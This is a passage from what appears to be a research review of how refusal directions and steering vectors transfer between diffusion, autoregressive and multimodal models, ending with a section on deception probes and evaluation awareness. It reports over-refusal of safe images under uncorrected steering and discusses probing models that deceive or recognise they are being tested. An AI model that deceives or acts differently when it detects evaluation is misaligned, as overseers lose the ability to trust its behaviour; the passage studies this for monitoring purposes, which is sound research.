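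That conclusion goes too far, because they used the LLaDA vector in Llama without fitting a map between the two activation spaces. This was possible only because the two models' activations have the same number of coordinates. The coordinates of separately trained models do not correspond, so in Llama the vector is little better than a random one. Two autoregressive models trained from different random seeds would probably fail the same test. The transfer between English and Chinese avoids this problem because both languages share one set of coordinates.

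A fairer test would fit a map from Llama to LLaDA on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did between autoregressive models, and then use it to transfer the refusal direction. This would need a baseline, such as the same transfer between Llama and another autoregressive model. If the direction transferred to LLaDA about as well as in the baseline, the objective would make little difference to whether the models share the concept.

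### From text to images and video

Many multimodal models consist of an image encoder, a language model and a small network that turns the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, asked whether a refusal direction computed from text alone could make such models refuse unsafe images. They strengthened the direction whenever an input's position along it suggested that the input was unsafe.

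At first the method often failed to separate safe from unsafe images, because nearly all images shifted the activations towards refusal. For example, if harmful text scores 2 along the refusal direction, harmless text scores −2, and every image adds 5 regardless of its content, an unsafe image might score 6 and a safe one 4, so both would look like prompts to refuse. D'Incà and colleagues estimated this offset from images filled with random colours, which have no safety content, and subtracted it. In the example, this changes the scores to 1 and −1. The same kind of shared offset distorts cosines in anisotropic models.

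They tested five models on pairs of safe and unsafe images. These are the percentages that each model refused to describe:

| Model | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after | Safe, before | Safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2 | 43.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Molmo2 | 0.2 | 68.1 | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2 | 70.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2 | 78.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

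Without the correction for the offset, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images. The corrected method also raised the refusal rate on unsafe videos in all four models that can process video, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL 3.5. In Qwen3.5, it lowered accuracy on a general test of image understanding from 50.8% to 38.2%.

These results concern the type of input rather than the training objective. In each model, the direction comes from the language model, and the intervention takes place there too. Developers have already trained the connecting network to translate images into the language model's activation space, so it serves as a fitted map. We can't tell from these results whether the image encoder alone represents safety linearly.

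In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which generate both text and images with the same weights, one token at a time. They computed steering vectors for eight everyday concepts, such as happy or sad, from pairs of sentences or pairs of edited images, then applied the vectors to the other type of output. In the middle layers of UniAR, vectors from text had on average 84% of the effect on images that vectors from images had. In the other direction, the figure was 74%.

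In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors often steered images better than image vectors did. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to weak image vectors, since these had only about half the effect they had in UniAR. UniAR's image tokens come from an encoder aligned with language, while the other two models use image tokens learned by reconstructing pixels. The objective used to learn the image tokens may therefore affect how well concepts transfer, but the models also differ in other ways.

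Left and right hardly transferred in any model, and size transferred much better from text to images than from images to text. None of the eight concepts is about safety. All three models learned to predict the next token for both text and images, so the study shows that one objective can give text and images a common direction, but it didn't test any other objective.

### Deception and evaluation awareness

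None of these studies tests deception or evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it) in a masked or contrastive model. The work on masked diffusion covers only refusal. The deception probes of Yoo and Skapars come from an autoregressive model, and they had trouble even with new scenarios in that same model.

Such a test is feasible now for masked diffusion models. LLaDA can hold a conversation, so researchers could give it the same role-playing scenarios as an autoregressive model, fit a deception probe to each model's activations and compare how well the probes work on new scenarios. They would have to record LLaDA's activations at the same unmasking step each time.

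CLIP, a contrastive model, produces no text and so cannot lie to anyone. A probe on CLIP might detect that a picture or caption shows one person deceiving another, but that is a different concept from the model's own deception. Even an accurate probe of this kind would not help anyone monitor a model that generates text.

Harmfulness is easier to compare because it is a property of the request, so researchers could study it without the model having to answer. They could do this even in base models, such as the matched masked and autoregressive models of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues.
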